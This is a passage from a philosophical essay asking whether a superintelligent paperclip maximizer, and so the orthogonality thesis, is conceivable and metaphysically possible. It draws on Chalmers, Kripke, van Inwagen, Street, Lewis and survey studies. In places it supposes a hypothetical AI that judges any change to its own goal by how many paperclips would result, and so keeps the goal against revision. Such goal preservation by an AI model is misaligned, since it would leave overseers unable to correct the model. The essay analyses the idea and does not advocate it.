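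Yudkowsky sketches how a paperclip maximizer would work internally. The agent predicts how many paperclips a given policy would produce and searches for a policy that would produce a lot of them. Both are questions of fact. The agent never asks whether it ought to make paperclips or whether its goal is justified, and when it considers rewriting its own code, it asks only how many paperclips the new code would produce. This sketch is much better than a picture of heaps of paperclips, because it rules out the possibility that the agent is secretly making them for payment or pleasure. However, it doesn't explain how the search for a good policy works, and nearly all of the agent's intelligence is in that search, so the agent is positively conceivable only in outline.

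For ideal positive conceivability, it must be possible to fill in that blank and every other missing detail without contradiction. Nobody can check this directly. Chalmers thinks that something that survives serious reflection will very rarely turn out not to be ideally conceivable, but he mentions a possible exception. The logician Gottlob Frege had good reasons to accept a set of all sets, and those reasons held up under considerable reflection until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction.

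Chalmers also discusses a puzzle due to José Benardete that is closer to the paperclip maximizer. One grim reaper will kill you at 1:00 if you are still alive, a second will do so at 12:30, a third at 12:15, and so on without end, each halving the time since noon. You cannot die in any other way. You can't survive past noon, because some reaper would already have killed you. But no reaper can kill you either, because an earlier one would have done it first. Each reaper is easy to conceive of, and combining them seems harmless, but the combination is contradictory. The orthogonality thesis is also about combinations, and someone can conceive of a superintelligence, and separately of a creature that wants only paperclips, without having conceived of one agent that is both.

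### Parfit's hedonist and Street's eccentrics

Bostrom's sand-grain counter adds little to the case for premise 1. We imagine it the same way we imagine the paperclip maximizer, replacing one noun with another, so any flaw in how we imagine one is also a flaw in how we imagine the other. Imagining a single strange agent in greater depth would help more, and some moral philosophers have tried this with strange people.

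The best known of these agents is Parfit's hedonist, the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Parfit removes anything that might make the man's preference sensible, so his indifference is a bare fact about him. The man knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar.

The philosopher Sharon Street asked in 2009 what such a life would be like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, describes the two ways she fills in the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to get out of it. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week.

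In Street's second version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. She calls him Indy and supposes that his psychology follows a regular cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and does not really suffer. Street suggests that he no longer seems so obviously irrational once we picture this in detail.

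The post objects that Indy is no longer the man Parfit described. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. He seems to be responding to a difference in how pain affects him, and the day of the week is incidental. To restore Parfit's case, the post imagines a machine that can give Indy exactly the experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. He must choose between this and moderate suffering on Wednesday. Someone with genuine Future-Tuesday-Indifference would, by definition, choose the intense suffering. If Indy refuses it, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he accepts it, he looks as irrational as Parfit thought.

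The two sides in this exchange disagree about whether the hedonist is irrational. Neither denies that he is conceivable, and they would have to be able to conceive of him to call him irrational. But the exchange gives a reason for caution about premise 1, because the added detail made the man easier to understand partly by turning him into a different person. The same can happen with the paperclip maximizer. If we make sense of it by imagining that it finds paperclips delightful, we may be imagining an agent that wants delight. Yudkowsky warns against a similar mistake, made by someone who wonders why an AI would pursue paperclips "when it wouldn't have any fun that way".

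The hedonist is one of several characters whom Street calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose values fit together perfectly and would survive any amount of reflection by their own standards. *Moral lottery* (2011) lists an ideally coherent Caligula, a grass-counter and a hand-clasper. Street uses them against the view that some truths about what matters do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If there were such truths, she argues, these characters would be hopeless at recognizing them, and we would have no reason to think we were any luckier. *Moral lottery* replies chiefly that we need not give every possible system of values an equal chance of being true. This reply defends independent truths about value without disputing that the eccentrics are conceivable, so one can evidently accept both.

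The eccentrics give premise 1 some support, since philosophers with opposed views about value find them conceivable after much reflection. But a grass-counter could have perfectly consistent values and only ordinary intelligence, so someone who thinks that only very great intelligence transforms an agent's goals can accept all of these examples.

### Van Inwagen and transparent iron

Peter van Inwagen would say that we have not imagined a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. In a 1998 paper, he criticized a kind of argument, common in the philosophy of religion, that starts from the possibility of something remote from ordinary life, such as a perfect being. As Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri explain in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he reasons that to call something possible is to say that there is a whole, coherent reality in which it is true. So unless we have some other source of knowledge,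 we must imagine such a reality in enough detail to show that the thing is part of it. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), the details have to exclude the alternatives on which the claim of possibility would be false.

Van Inwagen's main example is iron that is transparent to visible light. You might imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating it and holding up a clear lump to a cheering crowd. In van Inwagen's view, the world you have imagined is not one with transparent iron, because nothing in the scene determines what the lump is. To imagine transparent iron, you would need as much detail as a physicist gives when explaining superconductivity. In a passage quoted in *Modal epistemology made concrete*, he similarly complains that philosophers call naturally purple cows possible without asking whether there could be a suitable pigment, or whether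 real cow DNA could contain the instructions for making it and putting it in the right place.

He concludes only that we do not know whether purple cows are possible, not that they are impossible. He allows that we know many everyday possibilities, for instance that a table could have been two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes.

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is far removed from everyday life, and the usual picture of one shows its impressive results and its label without showing what makes the label correct. That would take an account of how the machine represents its goal, how it uses the goal in planning, and why the goal stays the same while the machine learns almost everything else there is to know. Yudkowsky's sketch covers some of this but doesn't explain why the goal stays the same, which is the part critics of the thesis are most likely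 to doubt.

*Modal epistemology made concrete* objects that van Inwagen's standard would also undermine the everyday claims he wants to keep. For example, we do not usually imagine Kennedy's arteries when we say that he could have died of natural causes. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that the standard depends on there being possible worlds, which they think is far from obvious. But they defend a weaker form of his skepticism, which they think is enough to support his lesson about arguments that start from remote possibilities.

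A defender of premise 1 could also say that agents differ from iron. A lump's atoms determine whether it is iron and whether light passes through it, and the imagined ceremony leaves those atoms out. But being a planner with a certain goal seems to depend on how a thing's parts work together, which we can describe without mentioning atoms, as we do with software. The defender would then need less detail, but would still need a description of a superintelligent planner, which nobody can supply in full.

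The defender might add that this gap is not specific to paperclips. We can't describe the workings of a superintelligence that loves humanity either, and the defender only has to show that if some agent could be that intelligent, an agent with nearly any other goal could be too. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't meet van Inwagen's standard. Cows and purple things both exist, yet he still asks how a cow would come to be purple. Similarly, someone who grants that superintelligence is possible can still ask how a superintelligent agent would come to have the paperclip goal and keep it. So nobody has yet conceived of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer in van Inwagen's demanding sense, although this is no evidence that one is impossible.

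### The smart creationist

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50%, thinks appeals to what we can imagine are misleading. We can also imagine an arbitrarily smart being that reasons perfectly about everything except that it thinks evolution is false, and some creationists are clever. Yet we expect a superintelligence to work out that evolution is true, because it can reason in general. The blogger thinks it would likewise work out that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

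The parody is a fair reply to anyone who treats the ease of imagining an agent as evidence of what a real AI would be like. We can easily change one part of an imagined mind and leave the rest alone, because imagining a mind doesn't require us to trace the connections between its parts.

The creationist example is weaker as an objection to premise 1. An arbitrarily smart creationist would have to predict which fossils lie in which rocks and how bacteria come to resist a new drug. If its belief makes these predictions wrong, then it is not arbitrarily smart, and the description contradicts itself once we fill in the details. Suppose instead that it predicts everything correctly because it believes that a creator arranged the world to look exactly as if evolution had happened. Then it is no longer clear that such a being is impossible. Wanting paperclips is more like this second case, since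 the want by itself does not make any prediction wrong.

The blogger could answer that the worth of things is a fact like any other, so a maximizer must be ignorant of something. This answer works only if a fully rational agent would also pursue what it saw to be worthwhile, and the blogger cites Parfit's hedonist to support that claim. The hedonist is an awkward example because Parfit stipulated that he has no false beliefs about the pain, himself or the calendar. It is hard to see what extra intelligence would correct, unless failing to see that Tuesday's pain matters is itself a kind of ignorance. The blogger also accepts, in a reply to a commenter, that an agent could in theory have such a preference. The disagreement is about whether a very rational agent would have it, which depends on what "rational" includes.

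### The size of mind design space

Some defenders of the thesis rely less on imagining a particular agent than on the number of possible agents. Bostrom asks us to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close together in that space because their brains are nearly identical. Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that an alien with a completely different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom thinks an AI's goals could be much less human than such an alien's.

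Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible specifications, so a claim of the form "Some mind has property *P*" has that many chances to be true. He admits that this argument is very generic, since it works equally well for any property.

The argument could fail because the number of candidates does not matter when one property excludes another. A string of a million bits can also represent a number, and only one of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> such strings represents an even prime, the number 2. If someone believes that superintelligence excludes a final goal of making paperclips, counting minds gives them no reason to think otherwise. The argument is more useful against a vaguer feeling that all minds must be roughly like ours, and Yudkowsky recommends it mainly for that.

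The parody about minds that think 2 + 2 = 5 has force here. Yudkowsky concedes that the size of the space of possible minds alone gives someone who finds such minds as strange as paperclip maximizers no reason to treat the two differently. Such a person might accept that both kinds of mind exist somewhere in that space but expect them to be weak or defective. Yudkowsky makes the same concession about one argument in the style of David Hume, which holds that a mind with different internal causes could rank making paperclips above curing cancer. Different causes could also make a mind give a different answer to 2 + 2.

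Yudkowsky thinks that other arguments for the thesis do not carry over to arithmetic. His reasons go beyond the point that false beliefs count against intelligence by definition:

- Rankings of outcomes are not out there among the quarks, so a designer can change how a mind ranks outcomes without changing how it predicts quarks. There is no similar reason to think that a designer could change a mind's arithmetic and leave its predictions alone.
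- An agent that wants paperclips can know as well as we do that science will lead to more of them, so it is at no disadvantage in doing science. An agent that gets sums wrong has no comparable way to keep up.
- An agent with a false belief will often have reason to check it. If it thinks the sky is probably green and understands what a sensor does, it will want to look at the sensor and update. A preference for paperclips does not recommend its own revision in this way, because checking a sensor and then wanting something else would not be expected to lead to more paperclips.
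- Theorists have written down designs for agents, AIXI-like ideals among them, that leave the goal as a free choice. Nobody has a design for an otherwise effective agent that leaves the answer to 2 + 2 as a free choice.

These reasons make a good case that the parody fails, because an odd goal is compatible with accurate beliefs in a way that odd arithmetic is not. But they are strongest as evidence that strange goals do not undermine an agent's knowledge, and a critic may care more about whether enough knowledge would undermine a strange goal. Only the point about sensors addresses that question, and it assumes that the agent judges any change to its goal by the number of paperclips that would result. Häggström made the same assumption and admitted that it was somewhat circular. The assumption is acceptable for a positive conception of the agent, because we are free to imagine an agent that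 works that way. Whether the agent is ideally conceivable is still open, since further reasoning might show that no mind with that much understanding could work that way.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Bostrom finds the paperclip maximizer easy to conceive of, but philosophers who write about AI are an unusual group. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett used nine preregistered studies with 3,895 British participants to examine whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one.

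In one study, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The text described the agent as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. The agent received higher morality ratings from people who read that it was highly intelligent than from people who read that it was unintelligent (partial eta squared 0.12, a medium-sized effect).

The later studies are more relevant because they used the thin sense of intelligence. Myers and Everett told participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it had. They also separated moral competence, which covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions, from moral motivation, which covered concern to avoid harm, wanting to help others, and fairness. Among 353 participants, high intelligence raised the ratings of both, with a much larger effect on competence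 (0.50) than on motivation (0.16).

In the next study, 362 people rated an agent of low intelligence and then rated it again after a breakthrough had made it vastly more intelligent. The breakthrough raised their ratings of moral motivation, and the effect was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (Cohen's *d* of 1.07 against 0.56). In a final study, 365 people were asked directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected moral motivation to rise by similar amounts in the AI (0.92) and in Tom (0.89).

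Many people therefore do not naturally think of intelligence and goals as independent, even right after being given a definition of intelligence that doesn't specify which goals an agent has. But expecting two things to go together is different from being unable to conceive of one without the other. Most of us expect a tall stranger to weigh more than a short one, but can easily imagine the reverse. The participants in the final study also expected the breakthrough to make the AI more dangerous (0.46), so they can hardly have thought that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. Myers and Everett caution that the participants may not reject a strong version of the thesis, and that the thesis could be true even if they did.

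Some of the effect may also come from the comparison, because the less intelligent agents were very unintelligent, and people may have rated them low on wanting to help others because they doubted that such agents wanted anything. Still, the studies are a reason to be careful with reports that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is inconceivable. Someone who tries to imagine one and keeps feeling that it would come to care about people may have noticed a real connection between intelligence and goals, but may also just be judging a machine the way people habitually judge each other.

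## Whether conceivability shows metaphysical possibility

Suppose premise 1 is true in its most demanding sense, so that no amount of further reasoning would reveal a problem with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. The argument still needs premise 2, the step from conceivability to metaphysical possibility, to show that one could have existed. The best-known reason to doubt premise 2 is that people can apparently conceive of water that is not H2O.

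### Water and its chemistry

Kripke's argument about water starts from the idea of a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything. "Richard Nixon" is rigid, but "the US president in 1970" is not, because someone else could have won the 1968 election. Kripke held that "water" and "H2O" are both rigid. If two rigid terms refer to the same thing in one world, they refer to the same thing in every world, so "water is H2O" is necessarily true if it is true at all.

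Yet it is easy to imagine chemists analysing lake water and finding some other compound, which philosophers call XYZ. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, reconstructs Kripke's answer, which is that you have imagined something coherent but misdescribed it. The liquid you imagined looks and behaves like water but is not water. Wright calls it an "epistemic counterpart" of water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Illusions* accordingly classes the impression that water could have been XYZ as an illusion about what is possible.

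If the words in "superintelligent paperclip maximizer" work like "water", the phrase might also describe something impossible without anyone being able to tell just by thinking about it.

### Whether intelligence could have a hidden nature

If "intelligence" works like "water", it refers to whatever underlying feature makes the people, chimpanzees and crows we first applied it to clever. If researchers then discovered that this feature is a single process that also makes its owner care about other minds, intelligence would necessarily involve caring, and a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be impossible in the same way as water made of XYZ.

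*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* raises the similar worry that we might yet discover some causal property of intelligence that perfectly predicts some property of motivation. A law connecting the two may sound unlikely, but that is no objection, since the law of gravity would have sounded wildly unlikely long before its discovery. Such a law would count against the metaphysical reading only if the property were part of what intelligence is, or if the laws of nature could not have been different.

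Intelligence in the thin sense probably has no hidden nature, because anything that predicts and plans well has it, whatever is going on inside. Being a clock is similar. A clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal, and we won't discover that quartz clocks aren't clocks. Likewise, a machine that lacked the caring process but planned as well as the cleverest creatures that have it would be just as intelligent in the thin sense.

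The same seems to be true of "agent" and "final goal", if having a goal is a matter of how a system chooses what to do. However, some people think that only conscious things can really want anything. If they are right, describing something as a paperclip maximizer implies that it is conscious, and philosophers disagree deeply about whether consciousness has a hidden nature. A defender of the thesis can avoid this dispute by describing a system that searches for whatever leads to the most paperclips and acts on what it finds, since such a system would be alarming whether or not it "really" wants paperclips.

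### Chalmers's two-dimensional reply

Chalmers accepts Kripke's examples but thinks they don't refute an amended version of premise 2. His reply depends on there being two ways to evaluate a sentence at an imagined world.

We can consider a world whose lakes contain XYZ either as actual or as counterfactual. If we consider it as actual, we suppose that our own world is like that. On that supposition, water is XYZ, so "water is not H2O" is true. If we consider it as counterfactual, we accept that our lakes contain H2O and ask what would have been the case if they had contained XYZ instead. If Kripke is right, they would have contained something other than water, so "water is not H2O" is false of that world.

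For Chalmers, a sentence's primary intension is its pattern of truth and falsity across worlds considered as actual, and its secondary intension is its pattern across worlds considered as counterfactual. A sentence is primarily possible if its primary intension is true at some possible world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. "Water is not H2O", for example, is primarily possible but secondarily impossible. Philosophers ordinarily use "metaphysical possibility" to mean secondary possibility.

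Conceivability divides in the same way. Something is primarily conceivable if you can conceive that it is actually the case, and secondarily conceivable if you can conceive that it might have been the case, given how things actually are. Primary conceivability never depends on observation, in chemistry or elsewhere, so it is the kind that someone can hope to establish by reasoning alone.

Chalmers's amended principle is that whatever is ideally, positively and primarily conceivable is primarily possible. Water is not a counterexample. When we conceive of water that is not H2O, we are conceiving of a possible world, one where the lakes contain XYZ instead. We go wrong only if we conclude that water itself could have been something other than H2O.

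This gives a defender of the orthogonality thesis only primary possibility, but the metaphysical reading requires secondary possibility. The two coincide if the words in a description have the same primary and secondary intensions. *The Inconceivability Argument* (Cutter 2023) explains a rough test for whether a word's intensions match. The test involves a twin whose experiences and internal organization are just like yours but who lives in different surroundings. A word is "twin-earthable" if the twin could use it to refer to something different from what you use it to refer to. "Water" is twin-earthable because a twin on a planet with XYZ in its lakes would use the word to refer to XYZ. Words that are not twin-earthable have matching intensions.

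"Good at planning" seems to pass the test. It is hard to think of surroundings in which your twin would use the phrase as you do and yet refer to something other than skill at planning. "Paperclip" passes too, or if it doesn't, "bent wire that holds paper together" will do instead. So the argument for the metaphysical possibility of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer becomes:

1. It is ideally, positively and primarily conceivable that there is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.
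2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is primarily possible.
3. The words in the description have matching primary and secondary intensions.
4. Therefore, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is metaphysically possible.

Chalmers's reply is unusually strong here because anything that predicts and plans exactly as a superintelligence does is a superintelligence in the thin sense, whereas something could do everything water does without being water. There is therefore very little scope for a metaphysical impossibility that only observation could reveal.

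The agent could still be impossible in a way that pure reasoning would reveal. The property of being an even prime number greater than 2 has no hidden nature, yet nothing could have it. A definition can specify a property exactly and still have consequences that nobody has noticed. But if the agent's definition led to a contradiction, the agent would not be ideally conceivable, so this would be a problem for step 1.

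### Necessities that reasoning cannot reach

Step 2 could also fail, but only if there are what Chalmers calls strong necessities. These are truths that hold in every possible world even though their falsity is ideally conceivable, and that can't be explained the way Kripke explained the case of water. Chalmers thinks there are no clear examples, though he considers several controversial candidates, such as a God who exists necessarily but whose existence no one could prove by reason alone.

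Cutter borrows another set of candidates from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. On a common view, particles arranged in the shape of a chair necessarily make up a further object. Yet we can conceive of particles in that arrangement that make up nothing, and none of the words involved seems to be twin-earthable. Denying that composite objects exist doesn't help if this too would be a necessary truth, because particles that make up a chair would then be conceivable but impossible. One can avoid this problem by holding that the principles of composition could have been different, or that they are true by definition, but Cutter points out that the first view is widely rejected and finds the second implausible.

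These examples give a general reason to distrust step 2, but it is less clear that they give a reason to distrust it in the case of paperclip maximizers. In Schaffer's examples, one thing exists in virtue of others, as the chair exists in virtue of the particles. To follow them, a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to claim that a superintelligence has some better goal wholly in virtue of its skill at predicting and planning. Cutter finds some claims of this form inconceivable, such as that a person is tall wholly in virtue of being smart, and he treats this as a good reason to think them false. Many people will find "kind wholly in virtue of being smart" just as strange, though not those who think that a clever enough agent would learn moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them.

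The critic also doesn't need to claim that one thing holds in virtue of another. Being red all over excludes being green all over, although a thing is not red in virtue of not being green, or green in virtue of not being red. Superintelligence might similarly exclude a final goal of making paperclips. But we can tell that red excludes green by trying and failing to imagine something that is both all over, and people who try to imagine a superintelligence with a silly goal do not usually report a similar failure.

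### Wright on inadequate concepts

Wright rejects the idea that we only ever conceive of a lookalike. He can vividly imagine finding out tomorrow that he came from another planet, like Superman, and that the people he calls his parents adopted him. If human beings necessarily have the biological origins they actually have, this could not have been so. Kripke's explanation does not seem to apply, because Wright simply imagines having certain experiences, without identifying himself by surface features that someone else might share. He concludes that we can conceive of some metaphysical impossibilities quite lucidly.

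On this view, conceiving of something supports its metaphysical possibility only if our concepts are adequate to the essential nature of the things involved. Wright thinks conceivability can mislead us in two ways. Our concepts may omit or misrepresent part of a thing's nature, as with water, or what we conceive of may be impossible for conceptual reasons too subtle for an ordinary competent thinker to notice. His example of the second is a mathematician who doubts Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and imagines finding a counterexample. The mathematician knows exactly what a counterexample would be, even though none can exist.

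Thin intelligence meets Wright's condition about as well as any concept could, since being good at planning is just planning well. His Superman example raises the possibility that an AI's final goal is as essential to it as a person's parents are on Kripke's view, so that a machine that loves humanity could not itself have been a paperclip maximizer. Even if this is right, it doesn't threaten the thesis, which requires only that there could have been a machine with the paperclip goal.

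Physicalists who identify pain with a brain process have to explain why we seem able to conceive of pain without the process. Wright suggests they say that pain has a dual essence, partly felt and partly physical, and that our concept captures only the felt part. A critic might likewise say that superintelligence has a planning part and a valuing part, and that the thin concept captures only the planning part.

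The comparison between pain and intelligence is weak. We know pain by having it, and the word refers to whatever we have, whereas Bostrom introduced thin intelligence by describing it. A richer property that includes good values would be a different property, and the critic would still have to show that anything superb at planning must also have it. The doubting mathematician is a more serious problem, because a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might be impossible for reasons too subtle for us to have noticed.

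### Yablo on modal error

In a 1993 paper on conceivability, the philosopher Stephen Yablo asks what has gone wrong when someone finds an impossible thing conceivable. He answers, roughly, that some fact makes the thing impossible, and the person either does not know the fact or does not realize that it makes the thing impossible. For example, an ancient astronomer might have found it conceivable for the evening star to be destroyed and the morning star to survive, because the astronomer did not know that both are Venus.

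Yablo is reluctant to accuse people of thinking they have conceived of something when they haven't. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Thoughts*, his collected papers, he does so only case by case, and only where the person could come to recognize the mistake. He calls this the "psycho-analytic standard".

These ideas suggest that critics of the orthogonality thesis should propose a particular fact that would make the agent impossible and that people who find it conceivable have missed. Saying only that we may have overlooked something isn't enough, because that is true of almost every claim about what is possible. However, this is a rule about when to accuse someone of an error, and people make errors that nobody can yet point out. The astronomer, for example, was wrong even though no one at the time could have met Yablo's standard.

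### The mirror argument

Premise 2 can be turned against the paperclip maximizer. It also seems conceivable that such an agent is impossible, and impossible as a matter of necessity. Let *m* stand for "there is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer", and write □ for "necessarily" and ¬ for "not". The argument then runs:

1. It is conceivable that □¬*m*.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. Therefore, ◇□¬*m*.
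4. If ◇□¬*m*, then □¬*m*.
5. Therefore, □¬*m*.

Step 4 follows from S5, the system of modal logic that most philosophers use for metaphysical possibility. In S5, every possible world is possible relative to every other, so the same things are possible in every world. If "*m* is false in every possible world" is true in some possible world, then *m* is false in every possible world, because the same worlds are possible relative to that world and to ours.

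The original argument's conclusion is that *m* is possible, and the mirror argument's conclusion is that it is not. If premise 2 is true of ideal conceivability, at most one of the two starting points is ideally conceivable, even though both seem natural.

Chalmers faces a similar puzzle about God. If it is conceivable that God exists necessarily, then by premise 2 and S5 God exists, but a world without a god also seems conceivable. He replies that it is much easier to conceive of a god than of a god that exists necessarily. He thinks the most we can say for a necessarily existing god is that we can't rule it out at first glance.

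One can say much the same about the paperclip maximizer. To conceive of one, we imagine a situation containing a machine that predicts, searches and acts. It is hard to say what we would imagine to conceive that no possible world contains such a machine. Picturing philosophers announcing a proof would not be enough, because they might be mistaken. Nor would picturing a mind that cannot understand suffering without caring about it, because the mirror argument needs a claim about every possible mind.

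This gives the original argument an advantage, though a modest one, since we can conceive of the paperclip maximizer only in outline.

### Mizrahi and Morrow's argument from self-defeat

Mizrahi and Morrow, in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?*, use an argument of the same form against Chalmers's principle itself. They say it is conceivable that the principle is necessarily false. If the principle is true, then it is possibly necessarily false, and therefore, by S5, false.

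To show that this is conceivable, they describe a perfect and omnipotent deity, loosely based on Spinoza's, that controls every event in its world. The deity has all its attributes necessarily, and its actions follow necessarily from them, so nothing in that world could have gone differently. People in that world could still conceive of things going differently, but they would be conceiving of something impossible.

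Mizrahi and Morrow expect the objection that imagination, like a telescope, lets us look into only one world at a time, so it cannot tell us that no other worlds are possible. They answer that they have imagined only one world, which contains a deity, and that the conclusion about other worlds follows from what the deity is like.

They also have a simpler argument, which needs only the claim that the principle is conceivably false. They ask us to imagine beings with a systematic defect in their modal judgment, similar to the oddly specific perceptual deficits of some stroke patients. Even after ideal reflection, these beings judge some impossible things to be possible, such as a particular object having been made of a different substance.

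The simpler argument doesn't seem to work. Beings whose reasoning is defective in this way have not reflected ideally, since better reasoning would overturn their judgments. Mizrahi and Morrow reply that this makes the principle a tautology, because conceiving of something would count as successful only if that thing is possible. Their objection would be fair if Chalmers defined better reasoning as reasoning that gets possibility right, but he explicitly declines to. If the beings are wrong about what an object could have been made of because they don't know what it is made of, their mistake is like the one about water, and a principle about primary conceivability already allows for such mistakes.

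The argument from the deity is harder to assess. Chalmers would deny that the deity is ideally conceivable, as he does for any necessarily existing god. Mizrahi and Morrow say only that, as far as they can tell, such a deity is logically possible. They rely on having found no flaw in the idea, as do most people who say that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is conceivable. Anyone who thinks this is too little to show that the deity is ideally conceivable should think the same about the paperclip maximizer.

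### The comparison with zombies

Most of this literature is about philosophical zombies, which are atom-for-atom duplicates of human beings that have no conscious experience. Chalmers argues that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, and that consciousness is therefore something over and above the physical facts. Some physicalists reply that zombies are not really conceivable. Others grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, which means rejecting premise 2.

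A version of the mirror argument arises there too. Cutter asks us to suppose it is conceivable that someone is conscious wholly in virtue of physical facts. This is then possible, by Chalmers's principle. If one fact holds wholly in virtue of others, they necessitate it, so it is possible that the physical facts necessitate consciousness. It follows in S5 that they do necessitate it, so zombies are impossible. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible must therefore say that consciousness wholly in virtue of physical facts is inconceivable. Cutter thinks they should welcome this claim, and uses it as the first premise of a separate argument against physicalism.

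Defenders of the orthogonality thesis who rely on premise 2 take on a similar commitment. They must deny that it is ideally conceivable that superintelligence necessarily excludes the paperclip goal. This seems harder to support by simple reflection than Cutter's claim about consciousness, because philosophers have long disputed whether understanding some truths could be enough to change what an agent wants.

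In other respects, the possibility of a paperclip maximizer is much easier to defend than that of a zombie. A zombie would be physically identical to a conscious person but lack consciousness. The equivalent here would be an atom-for-atom duplicate of a benevolent machine that wanted only paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that such a duplicate is possible. A paperclip maximizer can differ physically from a benevolent machine in whatever ways are necessary. A physicalist can therefore reject the possibility of zombies and still accept that of paperclip maximizers.

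Many physicalists also reject the step from conceivable zombies to possible ones for a reason that applies only to consciousness. They say that our concepts of experience are so unlike our physical concepts that we can imagine experiences and physical states occurring separately even though they cannot. Nobody has made a similar case about the concept of planning. So someone can reject premise 2 about zombies, even for good reasons, without having to reject it about paperclip maximizers.

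### Recombination

Yablo wrote in 1993 that philosophers had discovered no serious basis other than conceivability for claims about possibility. *Modal epistemology made concrete* lists several proposed alternatives, including knowledge of the essences of things and knowledge of what would have happened if things had gone differently. The one that best suits the orthogonality thesis comes from David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things.

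David Lewis turned Hume's denial of necessary connections between distinct things into a principle of recombination in his 1986 book *On the Plurality of Worlds*. Roughly, a duplicate of anything can exist with or without a duplicate of anything else, as long as the two are distinct and there is room for them. If there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, there could be a dragon next to a unicorn. Lewis thought that imagining things is often an informal way of applying this principle. On his view, we are entitled to think a unicorn is possible because there are horses and horns, and one could be attached to the other, regardless of how vividly we picture the animal.

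Lewis's principle does not apply directly to the thesis, because it is about distinct things, such as a horse and a horn, whereas an agent's intelligence and its goal are two features of one thing. Features of one thing can exclude each other, as red and green do. Bostrom writes of agents that "freely vary" along two axes, and Armstrong describes the thesis as saying that goals and levels of intelligence are "independent of each other". These descriptions can make the principle seem to apply, but anyone who claims that intelligence and goals are distinct enough to recombine freely is already assuming the thesis.

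The principle applies more naturally to parts. Suppose there could be a superintelligence in which one component predicts outcomes and searches for plans, and another scores those outcomes. Suppose there could also be an unintelligent paperclip maximizer with its own scoring component. By recombination, there could be a machine in which a duplicate of the superintelligence's planner sits next to a duplicate of the paperclip maximizer's scorer, with wires between them.

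That machine may not be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Recombination guarantees only that its parts could exist side by side, not that they would work together. The dim machine's scorer might only be able to count small grey shapes in a camera image. Such a scorer could not interpret a superintelligence's descriptions of the future, and one that could might need to be quite intelligent itself. The planner's skill also depends partly on the laws of nature, because it consists in what the planner would do in various circumstances. So the world containing the new machine must have laws under which the planner still works.

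A critic can also deny that any superintelligence could have such a planner to remove. Anyone thinking about a hard problem judges which questions are worth asking and which explanations are good. If a superintelligence needs these judgments, and if they cannot be separated from judgments about what matters in general, there is no planner without values to duplicate. Neither assumption is obviously true. A machine could judge a question worth asking only because the answer would help it make paperclips, as a chess player judges a line worth examining because it might win. But the argument from recombination cannot rule these assumptions out, because it presupposes that the planner and scorer are separate. It replaces a question about imagination with one about design, namely whether some possible superintelligence has a scoring component that could be replaced with another without breaking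 the agent.

### Conceivability as defeasible evidence

Many philosophers who deny that conceivability guarantees possibility still treat it as evidence that we can rely on until something defeats it. Mizrahi and Morrow think it is weaker evidence than these philosophers suppose. They argue that if something conceivable is nevertheless impossible, a brute metaphysical law must rule it out, since nothing self-contradictory is conceivable. So people who regard conceivability as mere evidence must believe in brute metaphysical laws. But nobody knows how to detect such laws, or how much of what we can conceive they exclude. They could exclude most of it, in which case we cannot even say that a given inference from conceivability to possibility will probably succeed.

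This argument is about ideal conceivability, but people have only the impression that something is conceivable. That impression can be wrong because of an undiscovered contradiction, even if there are no brute laws. One can therefore treat it as fallible evidence of possibility without believing in brute laws. If such laws do exist, our not knowing how many things they exclude is no reason to think that the number is large.

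Wright is more generous, suggesting that we could treat a claim as metaphysically possible by default until someone gives grounds for a necessity that conflicts with it. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would then count as possible until shown otherwise. The mirror argument shows that this rule must be restricted to claims that do not themselves mention possibility or necessity. Otherwise, "*m* is necessarily false" would also be possible by default, so by S5 *m* would be impossible, and the defaults would conflict. The restricted rule favors the thesis, but it only determines who has to produce an argument and doesn't indicate how confident anyone should be.

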